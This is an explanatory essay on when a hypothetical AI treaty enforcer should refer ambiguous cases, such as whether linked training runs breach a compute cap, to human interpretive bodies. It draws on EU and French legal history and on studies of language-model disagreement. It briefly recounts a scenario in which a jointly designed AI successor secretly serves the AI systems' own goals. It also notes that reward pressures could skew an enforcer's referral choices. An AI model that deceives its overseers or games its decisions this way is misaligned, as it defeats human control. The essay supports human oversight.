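# Referring ambiguous treaty cases from an AI enforcer to human interpretive bodies

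## What an AI treaty enforcer is, and why it would hand some cases to people

An AI treaty enforcer is an AI system that the parties to a treaty authorise to judge compliance and apply agreed consequences, such as a fine, the loss of a trade benefit or, in a treaty about AI, the suspension of access to computer chips. No such enforcer operates today. Treaty organisations leave these judgments to people, though machines already do much of the monitoring. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency collects over a million pieces of encrypted data from more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors. Its secretariat (the permanent technical staff of a treaty organisation)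 inspects and reports but does not pass final judgment.

An AI enforcer would move part of the judging to a machine as well. It would eventually meet a case that it could not decide with confidence, and its designers have to choose what happens then. One option is referral, in which the enforcer sends the question to an interpretive body. An interpretive body is the commission, council, court or panel of people that answers questions about what the treaty means.

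An AI enforcer can be uncertain about the facts of a case or about what the treaty means. If a satellite image shows a building that may hold banned chips, the uncertainty is factual, and the obvious remedy is more inspection. But the uncertainty is interpretive if everyone agrees on what the building holds and disagrees on whether the treaty covers it, and more inspection won't resolve that disagreement.

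### Agents that restrain themselves

The idea of tying an AI's reading of a treaty to a human tribunal comes from work on treaty-following agents, which differ from enforcers in that they check only their own conduct. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) describes AI agents that carry out one state's instructions but refuse actions that would breach a named treaty. An agent here is a system that takes instructions in ordinary language and then acts on its own over many steps.

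Such an agent would write out its reasoning before accepting a goal or taking an action. It would pick out the clauses that its plan might breach and work through the plausible readings of each. Where the text left doubt, it would rank the readings using other rules of international law or the rulings of a tribunal attached to the treaty. It would then estimate how likely the plan was to count as a breach and compare the estimate with an acceptable level of legal risk, which the treaty could set. If the estimate exceeded that level, the agent would refuse and look for another way to do the job.

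Maas and Olasunkanmi call the treaty text an "infrastructural" constraint. Developers build it into the agent as a limit on the goals it may accept and the means it may use, much as AI companies already train models on a written constitution or specification. The scheme does not require the agent to feel respect for law. The agent has no legal duties of its own, since only the states have obligations under the treaty.

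The default rules for how the agent should read a treaty are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Article 31 requires a reading in good faith, according to the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. States may agree on special rules for a particular treaty, and Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that states could also set up a special arbitral body. Agents would consult its rulings and, as the case law grew, extrapolate from it. The body could rule after an incident, or it could work through hypothetical cases in advance to find where the text fails. Either way, it would tie the agents' readings to "a human source of interpretative authority".

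They acknowledge drawbacks. A treaty that already has an authoritative interpreter may resist a new one, and a tribunal that strays too far from what the parties intended could drive them out of the treaty. The precedents they cite include the World Trade Organization, whose adjudicators came to play a large role in interpretation although the founding agreement had formally reserved an interpretive role for a body of state representatives. The organisation's Appellate Body later became politically contested.

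Applying this to an AI enforcer extends the proposal. Maas and Olasunkanmi mention agents that police others only in passing, when they suggest that a treaty might require each party to monitor private actors' agents at home. Judging another state is harder. A treaty-following agent's reading is an internal check that, on their account, binds no third party, whereas an enforcer's reading applies to a government that may reject it. Maas and Olasunkanmi also expect states to want agents that lean towards legally defensible readings in their own favour, and think the parties could tolerate the small differences that result, but an enforcer that leaned towards one party would be useless to the rest.

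An enforcer also has no safe default when it is in doubt. If it holds back, a real violation may continue, and if it acts, it may punish a state that has kept its word. An agent that polices itself can refuse to act, and the consequences fall mostly on the state it works for. The case for a human tribunal therefore seems stronger for an enforcer than for the agents Maas and Olasunkanmi had in mind.

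### Why no text settles every case

Better drafting would reduce the number of hard cases. AI agents can take in very long documents, so the parties could write far more detailed treaties than usual and address likely loopholes in advance. Maas and Olasunkanmi see promise in this but doubt that it can eliminate hard cases, drawing on the point from contract theory that nobody can write a contract that covers every contingency. Negotiators run out of time or can agree only on generalities, and a longer text has more clauses that could conflict.

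Texts fall short in different ways, and it helps to keep four of them apart.

- **Ambiguity** means that the words carry two or more distinct meanings. "Each party shall declare data centres and laboratories with more than 1,000 chips" may require the declaration of every data centre, or only of those with more than 1,000 chips.
- **Vagueness** means that a single meaning has no sharp edge. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues restricts research that would "materially advance" progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A tenfold saving in training cost surely qualifies and a 0.1% saving surely does not, but the words mark no point in between.
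- **A gap** is a situation for which the drafters made no rule. A treaty that bars the sale of chips to outsiders may contain nothing on renting them out over the internet.
- **A conflict** arises when two clear clauses demand incompatible things. One orders the enforcer to shut down any data centre that breaks the cap, another forbids it to interrupt hospital services, and one data centre does both kinds of work.

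These differences affect how much authority a ruling needs. An interpretive body resolves an ambiguity by choosing between meanings the text already has, but it fills a gap by adding something the parties never agreed on, so they may reasonably want more say over how gaps are filled.

Interpreters can also use the Vienna rules to resolve many apparent ambiguities without a referral. They can look at the rest of the treaty, later agreements and the parties' conduct, and if the meaning is still unclear, the negotiating records. A principle of effectiveness favours the reading that lets the treaty achieve its purpose. Even so, as Maas and Olasunkanmi concede, several acceptable readings may remain, some much more favourable to one party than to another.

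### One training run or two

A fictional case shows how that can happen. A treaty caps "any training run" at 10^24 operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs while adjusting a model. An AI enforcer monitors the parties' data centres and can suspend access to chips. State A trains one model with 0.7 × 10^24 operations. It then trains a second model on the first one's outputs, a technique called distillation that can pass on much of the first model's ability. The second run takes another 0.6 × 10^24 operations and ends in 20 days.

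Nobody disputes these figures, so the only uncertainty is how to interpret the treaty. If the two efforts count as one run, State A will have used 1.3 × 10^24 operations and exceeded the cap by 30%. If they count as separate runs, each stays well below the cap.

The ordinary meaning of the words favours State A, because each run starts and stops on its own and adjusts a different model. The purpose of the cap favours counting the runs together, since a limit on training means little if a state can split a large effort into a chain of smaller runs that pass on their gains. But this broader reading has no obvious stopping point. If the compute used to train the teacher counts toward the second model's total, the compute used to train the teacher's teacher would seem to count too. A compromise might count only part of the first model's compute. State A would then break the cap only if that part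 exceeded 0.4 × 10^24, or four-sevenths of what the first run used. But the phrase "any training run" gives no basis for choosing a fraction.

Once the second run ends, the model exists, and suspending access to chips will not undo the training. But if the enforcer suspends access now and turns out to be wrong, State A loses weeks of lawful work. The treaty therefore needs a pending rule, which states what a party may do while its question is unanswered.

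The 10^24 figure comes from the draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, the MIRI team explains that the number is a cautious guess. Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would need, and the cap is below what some near-frontier models of 2025 had already used. The team would rather limit capabilities directly, but developers can only measure those after training, when it may be too late.

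Scher and colleagues argue that numerical caps, such as the 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests in a 1974 treaty, head off quarrels over qualitative language. That seems right for disputes about size, but State A's case depends on whether linked runs count as one run or two. The draft treaty defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", the adjustable numbers inside a model. Its articles on definitions and on training contain no rule for adding up linked runs or for counting a teacher model. Read literally, "an AI's parameters" suggests one model at a time, and so two runs. Another article restricts research into training methods designed to evade the caps, which suggests that the drafters would not welcome State A's method. MIRI acknowledges "technical ambiguities in FLOP accounting" (FLOP being floating-point operations) and calls for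 more work on them.

Under the MIRI draft, the dispute would probably surface earlier, and people would handle it. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve any run above 10^22 operations in writing beforehand, and either side may refuse or demand changes. A technical body can order a pause. Where compliance cannot be verified, an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, could have the means to disable chips remotely. The draft also commits the parties to a dispute process with its own timetable.

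### What current plans contain

Published scenarios come closer to describing an AI enforcer than this draft does, but they don't help with State A. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, the American and Chinese AI systems design a joint successor to keep the peace between the two countries, but it turns out to serve the AI systems' own goals. The danger in that story is the successor's disloyalty, and it doesn't involve unclear treaty clauses.

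The AI Futures Project's 2026 sequel, *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, is a recommendation, not a forecast. Under the plan, American and Chinese action would delay superintelligence until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising Kokotajlo's case, say this would allow roughly a decade of slower and more transparent development. The project's announcement of the plan describes neither an AI enforcer nor a procedure for disputed cases. Friedman criticises the plan in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, arguing that however good the monitoring hardware became, the parties would still have to trust classification rules, evidence standards and dispute-resolution bodies. State A's problem is one of classification.

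### The case for referral and the case against it

The most durable argument for referral is based on consent. Treaties bind states because states agreed to them. Enforcing a clear provision holds a state to what it accepted, but choosing between two plausible readings settles something the parties left open, and somebody needs the authority to do that. States could give this authority to a machine, but a human body is accountable in ways governments already recognise. A party can argue before its members, ask for their reasons and have a say in who replaces them, so a government that loses has less excuse to abandon the treaty.

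A second worry is that the AI will interpret the treaty strangely. Maas and Olasunkanmi quote proponents of law-following AI, a parallel idea for domestic law, who fear that an AI might reach "radically unorthodox legal conclusions" and be ready to act on them. The same writers note that the law is sometimes indeterminate, in which case even flawless reasoning could not find a single right answer. An odd interpretation would be more dangerous coming from a treaty enforcer, because it would apply to every party at once.

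Weak legal skill is a less secure reason to refer cases to people. In a test that Maas and Olasunkanmi describe, AI-written briefs entered anonymously in the 2025 Jessup moot court, a leading student competition in international law, earned average to superior scores, though judges found the substantive analysis wanting. Experiments by Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could describe the correct method for identifying customary international law and then fail to follow it. Those results concern older models and may not hold for newer ones. Defenders of an AI enforcer can also argue that human judges' reasoning is hidden too, and that parties could test an enforcer on many cases until its answers satisfied them. Such testing would help with skill, but it would not give the enforcer authority over questions that the treaty leaves open.

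The first objection to referral is delay. State A's run ends in 20 days, so a tribunal that takes three months to answer has in practice decided for State A, unless the rule for pending cases stops the run in the meantime.

Politics is a separate problem, because governments choose the members of most such bodies and pressure them. In the MIRI draft, the Executive Council decides by consensus, so State A could block any decision it disliked if it were one of the two founding members. One remedy is reverse voting, under which a measure takes effect unless the body votes to stop it, but this gives the enforcer's first opinion a great deal of weight.

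Referral may also weaken the deterrence that makes an enforcer worth having. Much of the appeal of automatic consequences is that a state cannot argue to avoid them, and referral gives it a chance to do so. Referral also rewards manufactured ambiguity, which is conduct or argument designed to make a case look doubtful so that enforcement is delayed or avoided. For example, State A might have split its training in two for sound engineering reasons, or because its lawyers saw what the word "run" would allow.

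These objections are serious, but most concern how many cases go to people and how quickly the answers come back. Few support letting the enforcer settle an open question of meaning alone. A treaty could instead let the enforcer decide every case and allow appeals afterwards, but that would work better for fines, which the parties can refund, than for model training, which nobody can undo. If the parties choose referral, they must set a referral threshold, the level of doubt above which a case goes to the interpretive body. This threshold determines the referral rate, the share of assessed cases that people must answer. It also assumes that the enforcer is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches its results. For example, about 70% of the judgments it makes with 70% confidence should prove correct.

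## Deciding which doubts to refer and who may ask

An enforcer has to work out what its doubt is about before it asks whether the doubt is large enough to refer. A tribunal needs inspectors to find out how many chips a building holds, but inspectors have no authority to settle what "run" means. Sending a case to the wrong people wastes time, and State A's run lasts only 20 days.

### Sorting the doubts

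One workable method is substitution. The enforcer lists the versions of the facts that the evidence allows and the readings of the clause that the Vienna rules allow. It then works out the result for every combination.

1. If every combination gives the same result, the enforcer decides the case, because the doubt makes no difference.
2. If the result changes with the facts but not with the reading, the enforcer asks the secretariat to inspect.
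3. If the result changes with the reading but not with the facts, the enforcer refers the question to the interpretive body.
4. If the result depends on both, the enforcer splits the case. The question of fact goes to the secretariat and the question of meaning to the interpretive body.

State A's case falls under the third rule and calls for referral, since nobody disputes the figures.

The case would become mixed if State A denied that it trained the second model on the first one's outputs. The interpretive body would have to decide whether linked runs count as one, and inspectors would have to find out whether these runs were linked. A ruling that linked runs count separately could clear State A, and so could a finding that these runs were not linked.

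The order of inspection and referral therefore affects the delay. Suppose an inspection takes 10 days, a ruling takes 90, and each independently has a 50% chance of clearing State A. Inspecting first takes 55 days on average (10 days, plus another 90 half the time), while asking the interpretive body first takes 95. Doing both at once takes 50, but half the time the body will have started work on a question that no longer matters. That wasted work seems worth accepting when a dangerous run is under way, but hard to justify when only a fine is at stake.

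Some clauses are hard to split into a factual question and an interpretive one, such as the MIRI draft's vague limit on research that would "materially advance" progress towards superintelligence. Inspectors can measure how much training cost a new method saves, and the interpretive body can rule on whether that saving is material, but the ruling covers only that amount and leaves the next case open. The enforcer would do better to ask for a criterion, such as a percentage, though the body might reasonably reply that choosing a number comes close to amending the treaty.

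A more serious weakness is that the sorting depends on the enforcer's list of readings. If the list includes only one, the enforcer will treat a dispute about meaning as a dispute about facts, or detect no doubt at all. This is the main reason to let others ask for an interpretation as well.

### What the enforcer would send

For State A, the referral might look like this:

> The treaty caps "any training run" at 10^24 operations. A party trained a model with 0.7 × 10^24 operations, then trained a second model on the first one's outputs with 0.6 × 10^24. The party accepts these figures. (a) When a party trains a model on the outputs of another model it trained, do the two efforts form one "training run"? (b) If they do, does all the computation spent on the first model count towards the cap? If only part of it counts, how should the enforcer calculate that part? The answers decide the case,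 because the two efforts are lawful as separate runs but exceed the cap by 30% as one run counted in full. If only part of the first model's computation counts, the party is in breach when that part is more than four-sevenths.

The strongest arguments for each reading, including State A's own, would go in an annex. The enforcer refers only the question of interpretation, then applies the answer to the facts and decides for itself whether State A broke the treaty. National courts in the European Union share work with the EU's highest court in the same way. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court clarifies its case-law in Cilfit* (2021), a press summary of a judgment, explains that the Court interprets EU law and the national court then decides the dispute. The interpretation also binds other national courts that face a similar issue.

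The referral's closing paragraph explains why the question matters, because an interpreter needs to know that. In the case behind that 2021 judgment, the Court rejected the Italian court's substantive questions because the Italian court had not explained their relevance, as Millet (2022) notes in *Cilfit Still Fits*. The referral also omits the puzzle of the teacher's teacher as irrelevant, since State A's first model had no teacher. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes advance rulings on hypothetical cases, which seem a better place for such questions than an urgent referral.

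### Judges who had to ask the lawmaker

Revolutionary France made its judges refer their doubts and came to regret it. The revolutionaries distrusted the old royal courts and wanted judges to apply statutes without adding to them. A law of August 1790 required courts to consult the legislature whenever they thought a law needed interpreting or a new one was needed. Lawyers call this request the *référé législatif*.

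The Assembly also created a *tribunal de cassation*, which could quash judgments that broke the law but could not retry the cases. The *Archives parlementaires*, the printed record of the debates, contain the article of 5 October 1790 that placed this tribunal beside the legislature. Referral was optional for a judge in doubt, but it became compulsory if the tribunal quashed two judgments in one case and a third court still ruled the same way. The legislature then had to settle the point by decree.

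Answering referrals took a lot of work. *Rapport fait par Jacqueminot*, a special commission's report on a single question of meaning that the tribunal had referred, fills 39 pages. Litigants had to wait for a legislature that was also managing a revolution and a war, and when it answered, it was deciding a dispute between people whose names it might know. Jean-Étienne-Marie Portalis, one of the drafters of the Civil Code, complained in 1801 that courts had been sending litigants to the legislature whenever a law was missing or seemed obscure. The *tribunal de cassation* itself had come to treat the habit as a denial of justice.

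Article 4 of the French Civil Code of 1804 allowed the prosecution of a judge who refused to decide on the pretext that the law was silent, obscure or insufficient. The drafters did not believe that a code could foresee every dispute, so they left judges to fill the gaps. Article 5 limited this power by forbidding judges to lay down general rules. Compulsory referral to the legislature lasted longer. A law of 1807 transferred the referred questions to the government, and Parliament waited until 1837 to give the Cour de cassation, successor to the Tribunal de cassation, the last word on a point of law once it had quashed a second judgment.

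Prussia had a similar scheme. Its General Code of 1794 required a judge who found a law's meaning doubtful to refer the question to a law commission, without naming the litigants, and to follow the answer. The code was detailed, often to the point of trivia according to the introduction to the *Allgemeines Landrecht für die Preußischen Staaten* in German History in Documents and Images. Even so, a royal order of 1798 stopped these inquiries during a case and required judges to interpret the law themselves and report the obscurity afterwards.

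The comparison with a treaty is loose, because French courts heard many private disputes, whereas an enforcer would have few parties and could have few hard cases. But a conference of the treaty's parties would be like the French legislature in that it wrote the text and has other business. If it were the only interpreter, referrals would probably wait as they did in the 1790s. The Prussian practice of leaving out names is worth copying where a treaty has many parties, though with only two it would not hide who was involved.

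### The EU's preliminary reference

The EU made its referral system sustainable by exempting easy questions. Under Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, any national court may ask the Court of Justice what EU law means, and a court whose decisions cannot be appealed must ask. This procedure is called a preliminary reference.

The exemptions come from the Court's 1982 *CILFIT* judgment. A court of last instance need not refer a question if it is irrelevant to the outcome, if the Court has already interpreted the provision, or if the correct interpretation is so obvious that it leaves no room for reasonable doubt. Millet recalls that an exemption for clear texts once allowed French judges to interpret treaties when only the executive could otherwise do so.

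The exemption for irrelevant questions corresponds to the enforcer's first sorting rule, and the exemption for settled questions would need only a searchable record of rulings. The exemption for obvious answers is harder to apply. Under *CILFIT*, a court had to be sure that courts in other EU countries and the Court of Justice would find the answer equally obvious. It also had to compare the different language versions and remember that a term in EU law may not mean what it means in national law.

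The Court kept these rules in 2021 in *Consorzio Italian Management*. It added that several possible readings do not by themselves amount to reasonable doubt, but that a court aware of conflicting judgments must be particularly vigilant. A court of last instance that declines to refer must state which exemption applies. The Court went further in *Remling* in 2026, ruling that the court's reasons for not referring must be specific even where national law allows summary judgments (Court of Justice of the European Union, *A national court or tribunal of last instance must always give reasons*, 2026).

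An AI enforcer could meet that last duty more easily than a busy court, by recording for each case the readings it considered and why it rejected them. The test of obviousness needs more adapting. The EU built its procedure largely to keep many national courts in line with one another, while a single enforcer would apply one reading everywhere even without referral. It would refer cases to obtain authority for its reading. The natural test is therefore whether the reading would seem obvious to the legal advisers of every party, including the one that stands to lose. *CILFIT* does not quantify obviousness, but a referral threshold for an AI enforcer would have to.

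The Court's workload gives some idea of the work and delay that referrals involve. Gaudissart's *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the Court of Justice* reports 580 new references in 2025, the most in five years, plus 65 that the Court passed to the EU's General Court under a recent reform. Preliminary rulings took 16.9 months on average, slightly less than the 17.2 months of 2024 but about 25 times as long as State A's second run. The workload can also rise suddenly. Italian courts sent 110 references, half of them in February, largely because one disputed migration policy had led to many similar lawsuits. An enforcer with many similar cases should send one question for all of them.

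### Signs that courts refer too little

The duty to refer is weakly enforced. The Court of Justice has no direct sanction against a court that fails to ask, although the member state may owe damages (Glavina 2020, *To Refer or Not to Refer, That Is the (Preliminary) Question*). Dyevre and Glavina (2019), in *Which courts are driving legal integration in Europe*, analysed every reference from 1961 to 2017 and found that a fairly small group of top courts sent most of them.

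Referral rates also differ by country. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judicial statistics 2025* (2026), French courts sent 17 references and Austrian courts 54, including those that went to the General Court. Per head, Austrian courts sent more than twenty times as many. Differences in the number and type of lawsuits may explain part of this, but probably not all.

Counts of references leave out the questions that courts chose not to send. To find those in Sweden, Nilsson (2026), in *The Questions That Never Came*, searched about 1.5 million judgments from 2013 to 2021 for any mention of a possible referral. Courts referred 60 of the 728 cases found, or 8%. The parties had raised the issue in 92% of the cases, but their 673 requests led to only 31 references. Judges raised it themselves in only 36 cases and referred 25 of those, which made up 42% of all references.

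A low referral rate doesn't prove that Swedish judges were wrong. Many requests were weak. In 85 cases a party asked for a referral only as a fallback in case it was losing, and the courts referred one of them. A judge who raises the issue has often half decided to refer, which would explain the higher rate in those cases. Nilsson also could not count the cases in which nobody thought of asking, which matter most for an enforcer with a blind spot, but cites a survey for the European Parliament in which 40% of the judges who responded said they had little or no good knowledge of when to refer.

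Interviews provide the clearest evidence that reluctance to refer can affect how judges apply the legal test. *The Unfolding Story of Judicial Dialogue in the EU* (Jaremba and Kappé, 2024) reports on ten interviews with judges and legal staff at Belgium's three highest courts. Most said that they referred because the law required it. But one admitted that the prospect of waiting a year or two was a reason, perhaps the most important one, to read the *CILFIT* exemptions more broadly. Others worried about asking a silly question, or expected an answer they would not like. The sample is small. The volunteers probably liked EU law more than most judges do, so if anything the interviews understate the problem.

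In 2018 the Court of Justice held that France had breached its duty to refer because the Conseil d'État, its highest administrative court, had departed from an earlier ruling without first asking the Court. Millet finds the reasoning perplexing, since the Court inferred from the Conseil d'État's legal error that there had been reasonable doubt. An audit of an enforcer's refusals to refer should judge each one by what the enforcer could have known at the time, not by whether its reading later proved wrong.

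An AI enforcer presumably has no reputation to protect, but its developers may make it similarly reluctant to refer cases. If they reward it for closing cases quickly, it will learn to find texts clear. If they penalise it each time the interpretive body overrules it, its safest course is to refer everything, which was the French problem.

### Who may ask

In the EU, only the national court can refer a question. The parties may urge it to, but it can refuse if an exemption applies. *Per Aspera ad Astra?* (Hilpold, 2026) argues that the procedure will stay limited as long as individuals have no right to obtain a reference and the *CILFIT* criteria remain unchanged. Under this design, the AI enforcer alone would decide whether a case was doubtful enough to refer. That would keep referrals low and stop parties from using them to delay, but nobody could correct the enforcer when it was confidently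 wrong.

The obvious correction is to give the accused party a right to refer. It has the most reason to find a reading that the enforcer missed, and it is less likely to accept a loss as fair if nobody heard its argument. The drawback is that there could be far more referrals. If every Swedish request had led to one, the courts would have sent about 700 instead of 60, and parties would surely have asked more often if asking always worked. A government whose training run continues during the referral has an even stronger motive to ask, so the right needs safeguards against manufactured ambiguity. A reasonable compromise is a right to put the question to a small panel of the interpretive body, which can quickly decline it.

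If the enforcer wrongly clears a party, only other parties will complain, so they also need the right to request a referral. They have a legitimate interest even in cases that don't involve them, because a ruling on the meaning of "training run" will bind them too. One Belgian judge told Jaremba and Kappé that an interpretation from the EU court in Luxembourg at least burdens every member state equally, whereas a national court's would burden only Belgium. But a rival could also use the right to harass State A, learn about its data centres, or get a stricter cap from the interpretive body than it could negotiate. Limiting these requests to facts that the enforcer has already shared with all parties would remove some of the temptation.

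The enforcer should be more willing to refer a question when both sides support the request. Excluding fallback requests, Nilsson found that Swedish courts referred half of the party requests that the opponent supported or did not object to, and 9% of those it opposed. The difference may exist only because stronger cases attracted less opposition. Still, if the accused and its accuser both want to know what a clause means, the enforcer has little reason to refuse.

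Some cases go unreferred because no party wants to raise them. Two rivals, for example, may both profit from a loose reading of the cap while everyone else bears the risk. The interpretive body could address this if it had the power to take up cases on its own initiative. The Court of Justice has no such power over national courts, and the closest equivalent is a lawsuit by the European Commission against the state, as in the French case. But members of a body that can choose its own cases could target an unfriendly government or use a minor case to rewrite the treaty.

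Drawing cases at random would make such targeting harder. The body could review a sample of refusals each year, but it would need the enforcer's record of every refusal and the reasons for it. If 2% of the refusals were wrong, a sample of 100 would have about an 87% chance of including at least one of them.

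## Measuring how unsure the enforcer is about the text

Under *CILFIT*, a court could skip a referral only if it was sure that other judges would find the answer equally obvious. An AI enforcer can imitate that test by putting the same question to many readers and counting their answers. If nearly all of them agree, the text is probably clear. A split is some evidence of interpretive uncertainty, and the enforcer can use its size as a measure of that uncertainty.

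### Counting verdicts

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, turned this idea into a formula. They were studying the written principles that AI companies use to train models, and their starting point was that sensible readers can apply one principle to the same conversation and reach opposite verdicts. Their method begins with a set of "reasonable interpreters". An interpreter qualifies if its way of reading relies on the rule's text, has some legal or practical support, and does not contradict itself. Each interpreter receives the same rule and the same scenario and returns a verdict, such as "complies" or "breaches". The spread of the verdicts is their Shannon entropy:

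D = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

P(y) is the share of interpreters that returned verdict y, and the sum runs over all possible verdicts. With two possible verdicts, D ranges from 0 bits, when all the interpreters agree, to 1 bit, when they split evenly.

If 18 of 20 interpreters find a breach and 2 do not, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits. An 11 to 9 split gives about 0.99 bits, almost the same as the 1 bit for a tie. Because entropy rises steeply with the first few dissenters and then flattens, it separates clear cases from doubtful ones well but ranks the doubtful ones poorly. It is also the same whether 11 interpreters found a breach or 11 found none, so the enforcer has to keep the share who found a breach as well.

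The enforcer must also choose what the panel votes on. State A's case has at least three possible readings: the two efforts are separate runs, they are one run counted in full, or they are one run counted in part. A panel that split 7, 7 and 6 over these would have an entropy of 1.58 bits, close to the maximum for three answers. But if the second run alone had used 1.2 × 10^24 operations, State A would have broken the cap under all three readings, so the split would not change the result. The enforcer should therefore measure disagreement about the result to decide whether to refer the case, and use disagreement about the readings to draft the question.

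### A test on 5,000 conversations

He and colleagues built their interpreters in two ways. One panel consisted of five openly available models: two versions of Alibaba's Qwen, two of Google's Gemma and one of Meta's Llama. The other was a single model that read each rule under 12 strategies, which the researchers adapted from the canons that lawyers use to interpret statutes. Under one strategy, for example, the model keeps narrowly to the words, and under another it reads them broadly in light of the rule's purpose.

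The rules came from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, and the scenarios were real conversations between people and chatbots. The five-model panel first applied 56 rules to 1,000 conversations. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two of those 20, including a rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one model dissented in more than 85%.

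He and colleagues then had the models apply the five most disputed rules to 5,000 conversations, once with no guidance on how to interpret them and once under each strategy. Disagreement was highest, or close to highest, with no guidance. Giving all the models the same strategy usually reduced it, although for some rules only a few of the strategies helped. They also used the entropy score to rewrite unclear rules.

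These rates of disagreement probably overstate how much interpreters would disagree about a treaty, because treaty wording such as "any training run" is far more precise than "humanity's benefit". Chatbot conversations also differ greatly from the conduct of states. The researchers note that even a rule all interpreters read the same way may not match what its author intended.

Without guidance, all five models leaned towards broad readings on average, though not for every rule. This matters for State A because the broad reading of the cap counts linked runs together. An unguided panel might therefore find a breach more often than a council of diplomats who keep close to the wording.

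Guidance would help, but choosing it is a legal question. The Vienna rules combine words, context and purpose, so a purely textual or purely purposive strategy would be a poor model of a treaty interpreter. A better approach would be to instruct every interpreter to apply Article 31 and vary which element each examines first. Narrowing the strategies also tends to reduce the entropy, whether or not the text is any clearer. Someone who removed every strategy that favours State A would make the clause look settled, which is a reason for the parties to agree on the list themselves.

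### Asking one model many times

The simplest panel is a single model asked the same question repeatedly. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the verdict can change from one run to the next. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5, and measured each model's stability as the share of runs that returned its most common answer.

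Repeated sampling seems to measure one model's indecision more than the text's ambiguity. The models were mostly unstable on different questions, whereas ambiguity in the text should have made them waver on the same ones. There is some evidence that instability does reflect the text. A legal expert reviewed pairs of answers in which one model had found for opposite parties on the same question, and judged none of the analyses unsound. This suggests an unstable answer marks a question on which both sides have a case. Repeated sampling also misses any mistake that the model makes every time.

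Rewording the question is a harder test. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) put 138 insurance disputes to 15 models, each in nine phrasings. One dispute was whether a satellite navigation device damaged in a crash counts as a car "accessory". The phrasings ranged from a plain "is he covered, yes or no?" to asking whether the model disagreed that he was not covered. In 2,061 of the 2,070 pairings of dispute and model, the model gave both answers at least once.

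That figure makes the models look worse than they were. Double negatives confuse people too, and some of the models were tiny. Purushothama and colleagues chose models with little or no training beyond the initial training on large amounts of text, because some judges and scholars had argued that this initial training makes a model a good guide to ordinary meaning. GPT-4, the strongest of the 15, gave the same verdict in at least seven of the nine phrasings for 125 of the 138 disputes. Still, when the researchers dropped the four most disruptive phrasings, the answers were unanimous only a third of the time.

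Newer models may well do better, and a treaty organisation could test this. A benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, now includes a component that measures whether a model's decision stays the same when the order of the options changes, the wording changes or the question contains a negation. The parties could require a minimum score on such a test before they admit a model to the panel. The enforcer should also run every case through the same fixed set of phrasings, so that nobody can choose the wording that gives the answer they want.

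### Models from different developers

Treaty parties would probably insist on models from several developers anyway, since neither the United States nor China is likely to accept verdicts from the other's model alone. A mixed panel also provides more information, because the enforcer can see which developers' models dissent. Suppose 14 interpreters find that State A broke the cap and 6 do not. If all 6 run on models from State A, either models built there read the clause differently or State A has trained them to take its side. If the 6 are spread across developers, it is much less likely that State A's training explains the dissent.

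Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) makes this point about software. Many models translated the same program, and one translation passed the checks despite being wrong. The error was found because a second model's output differed. Agreement is weaker evidence because the models share training data and defaults.

If the errors of each pair of interpreters have a correlation of ρ, a panel of n interpreters gives about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent readers. With 20 interpreters and a correlation of 0.5, that is 20 / 10.5, or fewer than two. Adding another 20 interpreters of the same kind would barely change the result, but adding one model with a different background might change it noticeably.

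Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, put 25 questions about what is legally reasonable to 26 models from six companies and to 500 people. Each question asked for a number, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. About half of the people had to name the reasonable amount and the rest the ideal one. The models' typical answers were mostly within the human range. But on 20 of the 25 questions the spread of answers differed significantly between models and people, usually because the models' answers were closer together. On the landlord question, most models answered 24 hours, while people's answers varied widely.

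The models varied more than people did on some questions, though, including how many days a government may detain an immigrant before removal. The models also had to answer without reasoning first, a restriction an enforcer would not impose. Even so, the result suggests that a panel of models will often understate how much human readers disagree. A high entropy score is therefore better evidence that a clause is unclear than a low score is that a clause is clear.

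### Disagreement as a guide to bad drafting

The strongest evidence that model disagreement can point to a flaw in a text comes from research on model specifications, the documents in which AI companies set out how their models should behave. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on more than 300,000 generated requests that forced a choice between two legitimate values. The models' answers diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of these requests.

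Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, which was also one of the five under test, judged whether the answers complied. All five models broke the specification in 0.7% of the requests where they answered alike, compared with 9.7% of those where they differed most. When five quite different answers all count as violations, the most likely cause is a problem in the specification. The researchers read such cases and found principles that contradicted each other or left too much open to interpretation.

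The judges disagreed too. Over 5,000 answers, each pair of judges agreed 68% to 77% of the time. In one case, a parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model wrote it. One judge found no falsehood in the curriculum, while another found that leaving out established theories made it inaccurate. The specification required factual accuracy but left unclear whether an omission could violate it. Before signature, treaty drafters could test a draft the same way on thousands of invented cases and reread the clauses on which the judges disagree.

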